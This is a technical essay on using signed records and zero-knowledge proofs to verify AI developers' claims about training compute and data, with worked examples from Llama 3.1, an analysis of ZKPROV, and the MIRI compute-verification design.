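A proof is only as reliable as the data behind it, and if nobody has signed the data, the prover can make it up. *Zero-Knowledge Compliance Oracle* (DROO, Bloo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Ethereum standard for proving that payments comply with money-laundering rules. In its simplest type of proof, the user enters risk scores from screening companies as private inputs, and the circuit computes their weighted average and compares it with the legal limit. Nobody signs the scores, so a user who enters zeros gets a valid proof of low risk, whatever the screening companies found. DROO and colleagues acknowledge this, and their settings for the United States, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates accept only the types of proof in which a registered company signs the scores.

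The signature protects only what is in the signed message, so the issuer has to include everything the regulator will rely on.

### A sample record

Suppose the 90-day training run lasted from 1 March to 29 May 2026. The operator's record could look like this:

| Field | Entry in the operator's record | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement type | Metered usage, version 1 | The developer presents a price quote as a usage record |
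| Serial number | 377 | The operator has no way to withdraw this particular record |
| Subject | Account 4471 and the developer's company number | The developer presents a smaller customer's record as its own |
| Quantity and unit | 25,920,000 H100 chip-hours | The operator's 1,080,000 chip-days pass for chip-hours, and the run looks 24 times smaller |
| Period | 1 March to 29 May 2026 | One month's usage passes for the whole run |
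| Method | Billing meter, counting every allocated chip, busy or idle | A figure that the operator copied from the developer's form passes for a meter reading |
| Scope | All the operator's sites; no other chip types used | The developer leaves out a second cluster in another building |
| Issue date | 2 June 2026 | A preliminary figure passes for the final one |
| Expiry date | 2 June 2027 | The developer uses the record long after anyone has stopped checking it for errors |
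| Salt | 256 random bits | A rival works out the chip-hours from a published hash |

The subject of a signed statement can be hard to identify. The operator knows which account used its chips but never sees the model, so someone else has to establish which model that account produced. The evaluator has the model and can include its digest in the record, which stops the developer from reusing a good result for a different model. But even a trivial update to the weights changes the digest, and the old result no longer applies. C2PA, the standard for signed photographs, has the same difficulty with edited pictures. Balan and colleagues describe its two solutions. A "hard binding" uses a cryptographic hash and breaks with any change, while a "soft binding" uses a fingerprint or watermark that survives resizing. For safety tests, the evaluator should use a hard binding because a short fine-tuning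 run can remove a model's safeguards, even though a soft binding would be convenient for models that change every week.

The statement type matters when an issuer signs several kinds of message with one key. DROO and colleagues include a different tag for each kind in the signed data, so a signature on one kind never passes as a signature on another. They found a similar danger with lists, because their circuits for proving that someone is on a list and that someone is not on a list use the same data format. If the software kept the approved lists and the blacklists in one register, a person could pass off proof of being on a blacklist as proof of approval.

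They also put the address of the receiving program into the signed data, so a signature works only with that program. An AI developer would want to use one operator's record with several regulators, so the regulator's name belongs in the proof rather than in the record.

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out the IETF's new standard for signed statements, under which an issuer can sign the hash of a sensitive record and register the signed hash in a log. The salt protects the developer, because without it a rival could find the chip-hours by guessing values and hashing each one, just as the regulator could find an unsalted test score.

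### Freshness and revocation

The regulator's random challenge guarantees only that the proof is new, and a developer can make a new proof from a two-year-old record. To prevent this, the regulator adds to the predicate the conditions that the operator issued the record after a certain day and that the record has not expired. The regulator also has to supply today's date, because the developer could otherwise choose a date on which the record was still valid.

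In the system by DROO and colleagues, the user supplies the time, but the receiving program rejects any time in the future or more than an hour ago. For signed scores this is the time of signing, so each signature can support new proofs for only an hour instead of indefinitely. The program also rejects any proof with an earlier time than the last proof it accepted, which stops an old result from replacing a newer one.

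An hour would be far too short a limit for AI records, and the right limit depends on what the record is about. The number of chip-hours used between March and May won't change, though the operator may correct the recorded figure. A running total for an account that is still training is out of date by the next morning. The evaluator's score of 11 also goes out of date, even though it describes a fixed set of weights, because people find better ways of extracting dangerous help from the same model. The Ethereum Foundation advises against building proofs on existing credentials when the facts change often and nothing on the blockchain shows how recent they are.

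An expiry date doesn't stop a developer from using an incorrect record before that date. Suppose the operator discovers in July that its meter missed a row of racks. It can sign a corrected record, but the developer still has the old one, which remains valid for another eleven months. The operator therefore needs to publish a list of withdrawn serial numbers, and the developer must prove that its record's serial number isn't on the list.

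An ordinary Merkle proof shows that something is on a list. To make absence provable too, the operator sorts the list first. Suppose the withdrawn numbers are 104, 250, 611 and 900, and the developer's record is number 377. The developer proves that 250 and 611 are in positions 2 and 3 on the list and that 377 lies between them. Because those positions are adjacent and the list is sorted, 377 can't be on it. The check on the positions is essential, because otherwise the holder of withdrawn record 611 could use 250 and 900 to claim that 611 isn't on the list. DROO and colleagues use this method and recommend dummy entries at both ends, so that numbers below 104 or above 900 also have neighbours. The developer does all of this inside the zero-knowledge proof, since openly naming 250 and 611 would reveal roughly what its record's number is.

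The regulator must get the latest Merkle root from the operator, or the developer could use June's list. Somebody must also keep the list up to date. The Ethereum Foundation points out that a holder can keep making proofs from a signed credential after the issuer fails, but revoking the credential still depends on the issuer. If the operator goes bankrupt, its incorrect records stay valid until they expire.

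An issuer can avoid this by publishing a list of the valid records and renewing it regularly. DROO and colleagues do this for identity credentials. In their reference design, the issuer publishes a new Merkle root at least every 48 hours. The issuer withdraws a credential by leaving it off the next list, and if the issuer disappears, all its credentials lapse within two days. A monthly list would probably be enough for training records.

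### Records the developer doesn't show

A developer can mislead with valid proofs about accurate records by leaving other records out. If it rented chips from two operators, it can prove that the first operator's figure is below the limit and never mention the second. It could also have a model tested five times and use only the lowest score.

Whether this matters depends on the form of the claim. Chip-hours can't be negative, so the sum of the records that the developer uses is never more than the sum of all the records that exist:

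sum of the records used ≤ true total

"At least" claims are easy to prove because missing records can only make them understated. If the records used add up to 5 million chip-hours, the true total is at least 5 million, though it could be 500 million. The same applies to a claim that at least two outside evaluators tested the model. However, an "at most" or "never" claim can be false if a record is missing, and most of what regulators want to know has that form: fewer than 10^26 operations, no score of 20 or above, no pirated books in the training data.

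For these claims, the issuer has to sign a total over a closed scope. The sample record covers all the operator's sites for the whole period. If the operator signed a separate record for each building, the developer could leave one out. An evaluator could likewise sign a statement that it had tested the model with this digest five times by 15 June and that the highest score was 11. It could also number its reports on each model and sign the final count, so the developer has to account for every number from 1 to 5.

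The scope still includes only what the issuer can see, so no operator can sign for its competitors. A regulator with a list of all large operators could require a record from each, including records of zero usage, which would turn "never" into "never at a listed operator". Compiling the list is a job for a government, and cryptography doesn't make it easier.

DROO and colleagues' proposal shows how easy it is to overlook the problem. Money launderers often split a payment into parts that are each too small for the bank to report, which is known as structuring. One of the proposed proofs shows that a set of up to 16 transactions contains no structuring. But the user chooses the transactions, and the receiving program checks only that the hash of the set isn't zero. The user can therefore leave out the suspicious payments unless the application using the proof ties it to the application's own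 records. A developer could similarly split a training run between operators to keep each part below 10^26.

A public log helps somewhat. Under the IETF standard, an issuer can submit each signed statement to a "transparency service", which adds it to a log that nobody can rewrite and returns a signed receipt. Every statement must name its issuer and subject, so a regulator can look up all the entries about one model and find the four test reports that the developer didn't mention. The log also makes forged statements easier to notice. However, Birkholz and colleagues warn that issuers can register only some of their statements. They advise verifiers to reject any statement without a receipt, which gives a developer a reason to register good results but not bad ones. The log is complete only if the evaluator has to register every test, ideally before running it.

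A log also reduces confidentiality, because the number and timing of its entries are visible even if it contains only hashes. Birkholz and colleagues note that someone could infer the order in which a company built and signed its products. A rival could count a developer's safety tests and guess when the next release is due.

### What the answers reveal

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the answer to the question, but a verifier who can choose the questions may learn a great deal from the answers. Suppose the operator's record also gives the training compute, 3.69 × 10^25 FLOP, and the verifier knows only that the figure is between 10^25 and 10^26. It asks whether the compute is below the middle of the range, and then goes on halving what is left:

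| Question: is the compute below … × 10^25? | Answer | Remaining range (× 10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | Yes | 1 to 5.5 |
| 3.25 | No | 3.25 to 5.5 |
| 4.375 | Yes | 3.25 to 4.375 |
| 3.813 | Yes | 3.25 to 3.813 |
| 3.531 | No | 3.531 to 3.813 |
| 3.672 | No | 3.672 to 3.813 |
| 3.742 | Yes | 3.672 to 3.742 |

The range was 9 × 10^25 wide at the start, and each answer halves it. After seven answers it is about 7 × 10^23 wide, and the verifier knows the figure to within about 1%. A rival who saw these answers and knew that the model had 400 billion parameters could use the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D to put the training data at 15.3 to 15.6 trillion tokens. Test scores are even easier to extract, since seven answers are enough to identify the exact score among the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100.

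The search works because each question depends on the previous answer. If the verifier had to announce its seven thresholds in advance, they would divide the range into at most eight bands, each about 1.1 × 10^25 wide if evenly spaced. Fixing the thresholds by law would limit disclosure further. If only 10^25 and 10^26 were allowed, anyone could ask as often as they liked and learn only which of three bands a model is in.

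Identity systems already use fixed questions. SpruceID's *NAMESPACES_MDL_AGE_OVER_18_ONLY* is a software preset that requests one yes-or-no field from a digital driving licence, showing whether the holder is over 18. The licensing authority must have included that field in the licence. *RETRACT ENTRUST* argues that verifiers' rules differ too much for issuers to anticipate every question, and proposes letting verifiers write their own conditions as small programs that holders run on their credentials. Because a dishonest verifier could abuse this freedom, the proofs convince only the verifier they were meant for. A common method is to prove that either the claim is true or the prover knows the verifier's private key. If the verifier is a regulator, it knows that nobody else has its key, so it accepts the claim. Anyone it shows the proof to can't be sure, because the regulator may have made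 the proof up. This makes leaked answers less credible, but the regulator still learns everything it asked about.

A developer who can choose the questions freely can also give empty answers, such as a proof that its compute is below 10^30. DROO and colleagues have one type of proof with fixed legal thresholds and another in which the user picks the bounds. When the user picks them, the receiving program rejects bounds that every score would meet, but on a scale from 0 to 10,000 it would accept a proof that the risk score is below 10,000.

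If regulators do need flexible questions, they should agree on a limit to the total number they can ask, between them, about each record. Otherwise regulators in Brussels could ask four questions and those in Sacramento three, and they could complete the search by combining the answers. The developer can't rely on refusing questions that get too close to the exact figure, because a refusal also reveals information. If it proves that its compute is below 4 × 10^25 and then declines to prove that it is below 3.5 × 10^25, most people will correctly conclude that it is at least 3.5 × 10^25.

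The public parts of a proof can also reveal information. In the Ethereum Foundation's general design, they include an identifier of the issuer's key, so anyone who sees the proof learns which data-centre operator the developer uses. To keep that secret, the regulator can publish a Merkle root of all approved operators' keys and let the developer prove that one of those operators signed.

### Formats for signed statements

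An operator could use an existing format for its record, called verifiable credentials and meant for things like diplomas and licences. It comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard* reports that W3C has adopted the data model as one of seven finished standards. According to W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview*, all but two documents in the family had reached that stage by May 2025. The family covers ordinary ECDSA signatures and BBS, and W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a draft of the main document, promises examples with zero-knowledge proofs. The format has fields for the start and end of validity and for revocation status. But the rules that Blockcerts' *VC v2 compliance report* quotes apply only if these fields are present, so a credential without an expiry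 date can still comply, and a regulator would have to require the fields it needs.

Software companies have their own formats for signed records of how they built a program and what it contains. In-toto and SLSA deal with the build process, while SPDX and CycloneDX list the components. In-toto identifies the files a statement is about by their hashes, which would suit an evaluator's report on a model digest. (Confusingly, "predicate" in in-toto means the content of the statement and not a condition that it satisfies.)

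The IETF standard can wrap any of these because it leaves the content open by design, although its examples all come from software. It became a Proposed Standard in June 2026. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which sets the rules for communicating with a log, was still a draft in May 2026. The standard requires an issuer and a subject but not a period, a scope or a salt. Operators and regulators would still have to agree on those, and on whether an idle chip counts.

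The proofs themselves are less standardized. In 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no common standard for distributing zero-knowledge proofs outside particular ecosystems, such as some blockchains. DROO and colleagues' proposal belongs to one of these ecosystems and is still under review.

### Web pages that nobody signed

Some operators may refuse to sign anything. The developer can probably still log in to the operator's website and see its chip-hours on a billing page, but a screenshot of that page or a recording of the encrypted connection would be easy to fake. In TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, the server signs a message at the start to prove its identity. After that, both sides encrypt and authenticate everything with shared keys, so the developer could have written the recorded page itself.

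*ORIGO* (Ernstberger, Lauinger and colleagues, 2025) presents a solution that requires no changes to the website. A third party runs a proxy, a computer that relays the connection and keeps a copy of the encrypted traffic. The developer proves in zero knowledge that this traffic decrypts to a page that meets the condition. The proxy then acts as the issuer by signing a statement that confirms this, although it never sees the page.

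Proving that the traffic decrypts correctly isn't enough. With AES-GCM, the most common cipher in TLS, a cheating developer can construct a second key that decrypts the same traffic to a different text and still passes the built-in integrity check. Ernstberger and colleagues therefore make the developer prove that its key comes from the opening exchange of this connection. To reduce computation, they let the developer disclose some harmless intermediate values so that the proxy can do part of the checking outside the circuit. The complete circuit has about 400,000 equations.

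A test of the system on PayPal's payment service used a proxy in Munich and clients in six cities around the world. Creating, sending and checking the proof took 1.4 to 2.1 seconds. The two sides exchanged only 2.4 kB at this stage, but the client first needed a proving key of about 112 MB, and the proof system requires a trusted setup. In an extended version, the proxy signs a Merkle root of the page, with a salt for every entry, so the developer can answer new questions later without opening a new connection.

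Ernstberger and colleagues assume that the server is honest, that the client and the proxy don't collude, and that the client can't intercept traffic between the proxy and the server. A client that could intercept this traffic could impersonate the server, because the client has the keys. They suggest that the proxy connect only to approved domain names and use secure address lookups, and that clients be unable to predict which proxy they will get.

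The assumption that the server is honest is the most troublesome one for AI developers. Some of the largest developers own the data centres where they train, so the billing page would come from their own server. An independent operator's page is better evidence, but it may cover only one account in one region, and the operator has no reason to include a closed scope or an expiry date. The proxy can confirm only that the server sent the page.

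## Claims about training compute

The data-centre operator is an obvious issuer for claims about compute, since it already meters its customers' chip-hours for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that operators could also verify a customer's total compute and whether the customer is training a model or serving one to users. Operators can probably tell training from serving using only the data they already collect. But the proposal also lets developers supply compute figures to the operator, and an operator that signed those would only be repeating the developer's claim.

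No large cloud company appears to sign usage statements for regulators today. Starting to do so would be fairly easy, since the usage numbers are in the billing system. The bigger problem is that a billing meter shows how long a developer had the chips but not how fast the chips worked.

### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published unusually detailed figures for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Its Llama Team reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that pre-training, the main stage of training, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the 6 × P × D formula gives nearly the same result:

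6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose an outside operator had run the cluster, and Meta wanted to prove that the compute was below 10^26. The operator could sign the chip-hours. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B*, a page that reproduces Meta's model card, gives 30.84 million hours on H100s, or 78 days on 16,384 chips. From the hours alone, the regulator can only calculate a maximum, by assuming that every chip ran at its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second the whole time:

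(30.84 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (989 × 10^12 FLOP per second) = 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP

This is above 10^26, so the proof fails, although the run used only about 35% of that maximum and was well below the limit.

If nobody vouches for the number format, the maximum doubles to 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, because the chips could have run 8-bit operations, for which NVIDIA gives the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second. The regulator can't discount 8-bit operations, at least in Europe, because the European Commission's guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

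Signed H100-hours alone can prove that a training run used fewer than 10^26 operations only if the run took less than 14.0 million hours, or 28.1 million if someone also confirms that it stayed at 16-bit precision. For the European threshold of 10^25, the limits are one-tenth as high. Signed hours are enough for companies far below a threshold, which a regulator has the least reason to doubt.

Closing the gap requires a signed statement of the chips' average speed. Llama's 30.84 million chip-hours are 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds, so the run used less than 10^26 FLOP if the chips averaged less than 900 trillion FLOP per second. The Llama Team reports 380 to 430 trillion, depending on the stage, which is 38% to 43% of the 16-bit peak. A signed statement that the average was at most 430 trillion would lower the maximum to 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is easily low enough for the proof to succeed. The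 issuer doesn't need to measure the speed precisely, since any ceiling up to 900 trillion would be enough.

The record should give this speed in operations per second, because a percentage is ambiguous. Llama's 43% of the 16-bit peak is 21% of the 8-bit peak. Common monitoring tools also use "utilisation" to mean the share of time in which the chip was doing anything, so a training run can show close to 100% utilisation while reaching 40% of the chip's peak speed.

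Metered hours also include time when nothing was training. At 400 trillion FLOP per second, Meta would have needed about 26.4 million hours, roughly 4.5 million fewer than the model card lists. Breakdowns probably account for part of the difference, since the Llama Team reported 148 interruptions caused by faulty GPUs alone. Counting idle hours is harmless for an "at most" claim as long as the total stays within the limit.

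### Who could sign the speed?

Someone has to vouch for at least the number format used in training. Without any signature, the regulator would have to assume a ceiling on computing speed. If it assumed 60% of the 16-bit peak, or 593 trillion FLOP per second, Llama's maximum would be 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. But a developer that trained with 8-bit numbers and reached 43% of the 8-bit peak would be running at 851 trillion FLOP per second, far above that ceiling. If the regulator instead assumed 60% of the 8-bit peak, Llama's maximum would be 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP and its proof would fail again.

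An operator can measure speed if it manages the software on the machines. If it rents out bare machines, the developer controls that software, and the operator can observe only external signs such as power use and network load. These can reveal a wildly false claim but not the exact speed.

The chips are better placed to count operations because they carry them out. An H100 can already sign a hardware attestation that identifies the chip and its firmware, but the attestation doesn't include a running total of operations. For each number format, the manufacturer would have to add a counter that the developer's software can't reset. Chips could then sign daily totals even in the developer's own data centre, and the totals would be reliable as long as the counter worked and nobody had extracted a chip's key. A chip's total wouldn't show which model it was training, though, or what other chips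 were doing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also object that only a handful of companies make such chips, which is a weakness if states that distrust each other must rely on them. They estimate that custom chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install.

A hardware counter would count some work that the Commission's guidelines leave out. For example, developers often delete intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, and the guidelines don't count the recalculation. This overcounting, too, only makes an "at most" claim harder to prove.

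Network devices observe training less directly. The machines in a large run work on a batch of data together and exchange results before starting the next batch. For most of its training, Llama used batches of about 16 million tokens, each of which took roughly 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP. At 400 trillion FLOP per second per chip, 16,384 chips finish a batch in about six seconds. A device on the cables could count these exchanges, and about 2.6 million would correspond to 10^26 FLOP. Calculating the compute from this count also requires knowing the size of the model and of the batches.

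Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who want to use traffic records in a proof of training, consider two kinds of device. A tap is a passive device that belongs to the auditor and copies what passes through a cable. A SmartNIC is a network card with its own processor, whose firmware signs the traffic record and attests to itself. SmartNICs could go into existing clusters sooner, but an attacker might compromise the firmware or the supply chain, so in the long run they want taps everywhere. Neither device records traffic inside a server, where eight H100s typically exchange data directly. A developer could hide little training on a single server, since eight H100s running at Llama's speed for a year would perform only about 10^23 FLOP. However, servers could also do extra work between recorded exchanges.

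Network taps are ordinary commercial products. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of Deutsche Börse, which used 60 devices to tap and timestamp trading traffic in Frankfurt. But Cankaya knows of no commercial product with the simple, fast hashing hardware that AI verification would need, so signed records of training traffic are still a proposal.

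A human auditor could already sign a statement of the chips' speed. With confidential access to the developer's logs and code, the auditor could confirm the number format, the parameter count (P) and the number of tokens (D), and calculate the compute with both of the Commission's formulas. If the results differed greatly, the developer would have to explain why. For example, if 6 × P × D implied that the chips averaged only 10% of their peak speed, the software might have been very inefficient, or the chips might also have done other work.

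The two methods give slightly different totals. NVIDIA's benchmark figure for Llama 3.1 405B is 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for one sequence of 8,192 tokens, which would put the whole run at 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 9% more than the simple formula gives. This makes no difference for Llama, but a run that the simple formula puts at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP would be over the American limit by the other method. *Training compute thresholds*, a study of the EU AI Act, discusses the need for standardised methods. Until regulators settle on one, the auditor's record should state which formula the auditor used.

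### Compute that isn't in the usage record

The legal definition of training compute covers more than the final run. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that trains on non-public synthetic data must count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for samples it discarded. If it generated 100 samples and kept the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. A developer that starts from existing weights, or merges several models into one, must also count the compute used to train those weights or models.

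A company that fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B therefore starts at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, although its operator's record may show only a few thousand chip-hours. To account for this, the predicate needs a signed statement showing either that training started from random weights or how much compute was used to train the earlier model. The operator doesn't have this information, but an auditor who inspects the run can get it.

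The guidelines also exclude some compute that a usage record includes, such as compute for safety tests, failed experiments and training reward models (which score another model's answers during training). Someone would have to examine individual jobs to separate this compute from the rest. A smaller developer can avoid that by proving that its whole account stayed below the limit, because no single model trained on that account can have used more than the total. Meta's model card gives 39.3 million hours for all three Llama 3.1 models. At 430 trillion FLOP per second, that is at most 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a proof for the whole family would have succeeded without dividing the hours between models.

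This doesn't work for a company that serves models to millions of users. With 100,000 H100s running at their peak 16-bit rate, its account could reach 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. Such a company needs an issuer who can say which jobs belonged to which model.

### Adding up many records

A developer usually has many usage records, from different months, sites or operators. Suppose each record i contains a serial number d_i (which includes the issuer's name), the customer a_i, a start and end date, the chip-seconds t_i and the maximum average speed v_i in FLOP per second. The regulator publishes the developer's identity A, the period, a list of approved issuers and the limit B. The developer then proves that it knows k records and their signatures such that:

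1. An approved issuer signed each record.
2. The serial numbers are distinct: d_1 < d_2 < … < d_k.
3. Every record names the developer: a_i = A.
4. Every record falls within the period.
5. No t_i or v_i is negative, and t_1 × v_1 + t_2 × v_2 + … + t_k × v_k < B.
6. For each approved issuer, the developer holds a signed closing statement with the number of records issued to A for the period, and it has used exactly that many.

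The second condition requires the records to be in order so that it is easy to check that they are all distinct. Comparing every pair of 1.08 million records would take about 583 billion comparisons, while a sorted list needs only one between each record and the next. The fifth condition excludes negative quantities because billing systems can record credits as negative usage. If an operator refunded a million chip-hours this way after a service failure, the developer could otherwise use the refund to cancel out hours when its chips were training.

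For the fourth condition, issuers should end one record and begin another at the period's boundary. Otherwise, a run's first weeks might be in a record that starts too early to qualify, and the sum would leave them out.

The sixth condition stops the developer from leaving records out.

Here is how the sum would look if a developer had divided Llama's 30.84 million hours between three operators, each of which signed a ceiling on the average speed:

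| Operator | H100-hours | Maximum at 16-bit peak speed | Signed speed ceiling (FLOP per second) | Maximum at signed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.00 million | 4.27 × 10^25 | 445 trillion | 1.92 × 10^25 |
| B | 10.00 million | 3.56 × 10^25 | 445 trillion | 1.60 × 10^25 |
| C | 8.84 million | 3.15 × 10^25 | 593 trillion | 1.89 × 10^25 |
| Total | 30.84 million | 1.10 × 10^26 | | 5.41 × 10^25 |

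The proof succeeds with the signed ceilings and fails without them. No operator learns what the developer did elsewhere.

### Ways to cheat

Requiring each record to have a distinct serial number stops a developer from submitting the record for its least busy day many times to satisfy the sixth condition. Otherwise, a developer that wants a low total has no reason to count a record twice, because that raises the sum. Distinct serial numbers don't prevent honest double counting, which can happen when one company rents chips from another and resells time on them, and both sign records for the same hours. Records that list each chip's own serial number would solve this.

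If operator C in the table isn't on the regulator's list, the developer can leave out C's hours, which lowers the maximum at peak speed to 7.8 × 10^25. The developer could also rent C's chips through a subsidiary with a different company number, and the third condition would then exclude those records even if C were on the list. Operators therefore need to know who is behind each account, as banks do, and the regulator has to define A as a whole corporate group.

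Chips that appear in no record are harder to deal with. In a known data centre, the operator could sign a statement that all customers' chip-hours plus idle chip-hours equal the number of installed chips times the length of the period. An inspector could check the number of chips by counting them. The count would be useful in a case like Llama's, where Meta's cluster had 24,576 H100s but Llama used at most 16,384 of them. If the other 8,192 had secretly worked on the model for the same 78 days at the same speed, they would have added 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This method would not detect chips in a building that the regulator doesn't know about.

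Meta is also the most awkward case. The model card says Meta trained Llama 3.1 on its own custom-built cluster, and the Llama Team describes Meta's server design, storage system and job scheduler. An operator's signature on those hours would therefore be Meta's, and a proof based on it would still be self-reporting.

An electricity supplier is independent of the developer, but its bills are only a rough check on training compute. At 700 watts per chip, Llama's chip-hours come to 21.6 gigawatt-hours. The bill also covers cooling and everything else on the site, and it doesn't give a reliable maximum for compute, because a chip that draws less power can do more operations per unit of energy. If a developer owns its data centres, the signed statement has to come from the chips, a network device or an auditor with access to the building.

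### Verification between hostile states

Cankaya's 2026 design for MIRI assumes the worst version of this problem, in which the hardware's owner is a state working with all its companies and the verifier is a rival state that wants to steal their secrets. It also assumes that both states have the best hackers in the world.

In this design, taps sit on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. They hash all the traffic without interpreting it and send only signed hashes to the verifier, while the owner keeps the traffic. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the owner the same stream of hashes, so the owner can recompute them and check that the tap isn't leaking anything else. Each side records when the hashes arrive, because timestamps added by the taps could carry hidden data in their last digits. The owner can also list what the traffic was, for example by stating that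 certain hashes cover an answer to a user's prompt.

At any later time, the verifier can choose hashes at random and demand an examination of the data behind them. The examination takes place on isolated computers inside the owner's data centre, so the data never leaves, even in encrypted form. These computers form at least three separate clusters, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster rebuilds the original files, checks them against the hashes and reruns the AI computation to see whether it produces the recorded output.

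The powerful chips that rerun the computation may be compromised, so they never receive the output that the owner claimed. Otherwise, they could copy it without doing the work. A much simpler computer, which is easier to secure, compares the claimed output with the recomputed one. If the three clusters agree, they release a minimal result, such as a list of the hashes they checked.

If the owner can't supply data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the data matches but the rerun gives a different output, the cause could be cheating or a technical fault, and the two sides investigate. Cankaya regards this ambiguity as a serious problem. A cheating owner could blame a malfunction every time, but a verifier that treated every error as a violation would soon wreck the agreement.

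Random checks work well here because their power doesn't depend on the total amount of computation. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching an owner that falsifies 1% of its records, and 3,000 checks give the same chance if the owner falsifies only 0.1%. These figures assume that every check of a false record detects it and that the records cover all the traffic. Cankaya therefore adds inspections, guards, and defences against hidden radio or power-line signals.

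The taps are the issuers in this design, and a signed hash replaces the signed statement. The design uses the isolated computers instead of a zero-knowledge proof, but Cankaya would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical for such large computations.

The MIRI design does not rely on hardware attestation because hostile states are unlikely to trust commercial manufacturers to resist foreign governments, or their own. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips. The parts of the MIRI design that both sides must trust are analogue and simple enough to inspect, such as glass fibre splitters.

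Cankaya argues that total training FLOP is too little information for an agreement between states like the United States and China. The draft lists rules the two countries might adopt: keep AI systems' reasoning readable to humans, report models during and after training, deploy only approved models, and ban uses such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. Neither a signed total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP nor the share of computing power used for training shows whether anyone is following these rules. Cankaya considers using an approved model for a banned purpose the hardest violation to detect, and it requires no additional training. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass, meaning each time data runs through a model. The verifier could then recheck old records when the rules change or its software improves.

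The argument depends on what the parties have agreed. California defines a frontier model by the number of operations used to train it, so a reliable total would show whether a model meets the definition. A treaty that only capped training compute would still need some of Cankaya's safeguards, because a state could keep its reported total low by hiding workloads. The draft proposes comparing the recorded work with what the hardware could have done in the same time.

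Cankaya presents the design as a working draft and asks engineers to find mistakes in it. The parts for monitoring models in use are closer to practical than those for training. A model that serves users can run on a few hundred chips, with mostly text and files crossing the tapped cables. A training run may need a monitored perimeter around the entire cluster. The alternative is to tap the connections between the cluster's servers. These carry far more data, and engineers don't yet know whether simple fibre splitters work at those data rates.

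## Claims about training data

A data owner usually sees nothing of the training, whereas a data-centre operator at least sees its chips running. A hospital, for example, can sign a statement that a set of patient records is genuine and that a named developer may train on it, but it can't know what the developer did with the records afterwards. A claim about training data has to connect the data to its owner and to the finished model, and the owner's signature provides only the first connection.

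Developers mostly describe their data in model cards, which they write themselves. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) points out that nobody can assume these reports are accurate if the publisher is malicious.

Developers make three different claims about data. Let T be the set of all records that shaped the model's weights:

| Claim | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
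| "We used this data" | D ⊆ T, where D is the owner's dataset | A medical model learned from this hospital's records |
| "We used only licensed data" | T ⊆ L, where L is everything the developer has licensed | A music model learned only from songs under contract |
| "We did not use that data" | T and X have no record in common, where X is the excluded data | A credit model contains none of a bank's stolen records |

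Owners can sign D, L and X, but their signatures say nothing about T.

### How ZKPROV works

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) proposes a system for the first of these claims. Someone who asks a medical model a question would receive, with the answer, a proof that the model was trained on data that a health authority approved. The authority is the issuer, the company running the model is the developer, and the person asking is the verifier.

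The hospital first puts its dataset into a Reckle tree, a kind of Merkle tree that is efficient to update when many records change. It combines the tree's root with some administrative identifiers and a description of the data, such as "cancer", "female" and "age 65+". It signs this metadata and sends it to the developer with the records and the signature. The signature scheme, BLS, can merge several signatures into one, so a review board and a data committee could both approve a dataset without making the proof longer.

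The developer checks the signature and fine-tunes a base model on the records. It then subtracts the old weights from the new ones, layer by layer. Suppose a layer has only three weights, which were (10, 20, 30) before fine-tuning and are (12, 19, 33) after it. The weight change ΔW is (2, −1, 3). The developer generates a pseudorandom vector v for the layer, say (5, 7, 4), and computes the inner product:

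B = 2 × 5 + (−1) × 7 + 3 × 4 = 15

It publishes commitments to the metadata, the signature, the base weights, the weight changes and the inner products.

When a question arrives, the developer picks the dataset whose description fits it best, generates an answer and proves four things:

1. The hospital's signature on the committed metadata is valid.
2. Each B is the inner product of that layer's ΔW and v, and the developer derived v in the prescribed way.
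3. In every layer, ΔW = W − W₀, where W₀ are the base weights and W the new ones.
4. A hash ties the committed metadata to this question and this answer.

To keep the proof short, the developer folds the checks for all the layers into one check, much as Vega does with the steps of a hash function. Namazi and colleagues conclude that the model "could not have reached its state without exposure" to the claimed data.

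### A signed dataset beside a weight change

The four proved relations don't support that conclusion, because none of them involves the hospital's records. The signed metadata contains the root of the tree, but the proof doesn't open the tree or carry out any step of training.

Suppose the developer receives the hospital's dataset but doesn't use it, and instead fine-tunes the model on posts from a health forum. The three weights become (6, 26, 31), so ΔW is (−4, 6, 1) and B is 26. The hospital's signature is still valid, and the inner product and subtraction are correct. If the developer skips the training altogether, ΔW is (0, 0, 0), B is 0, and every check still passes.

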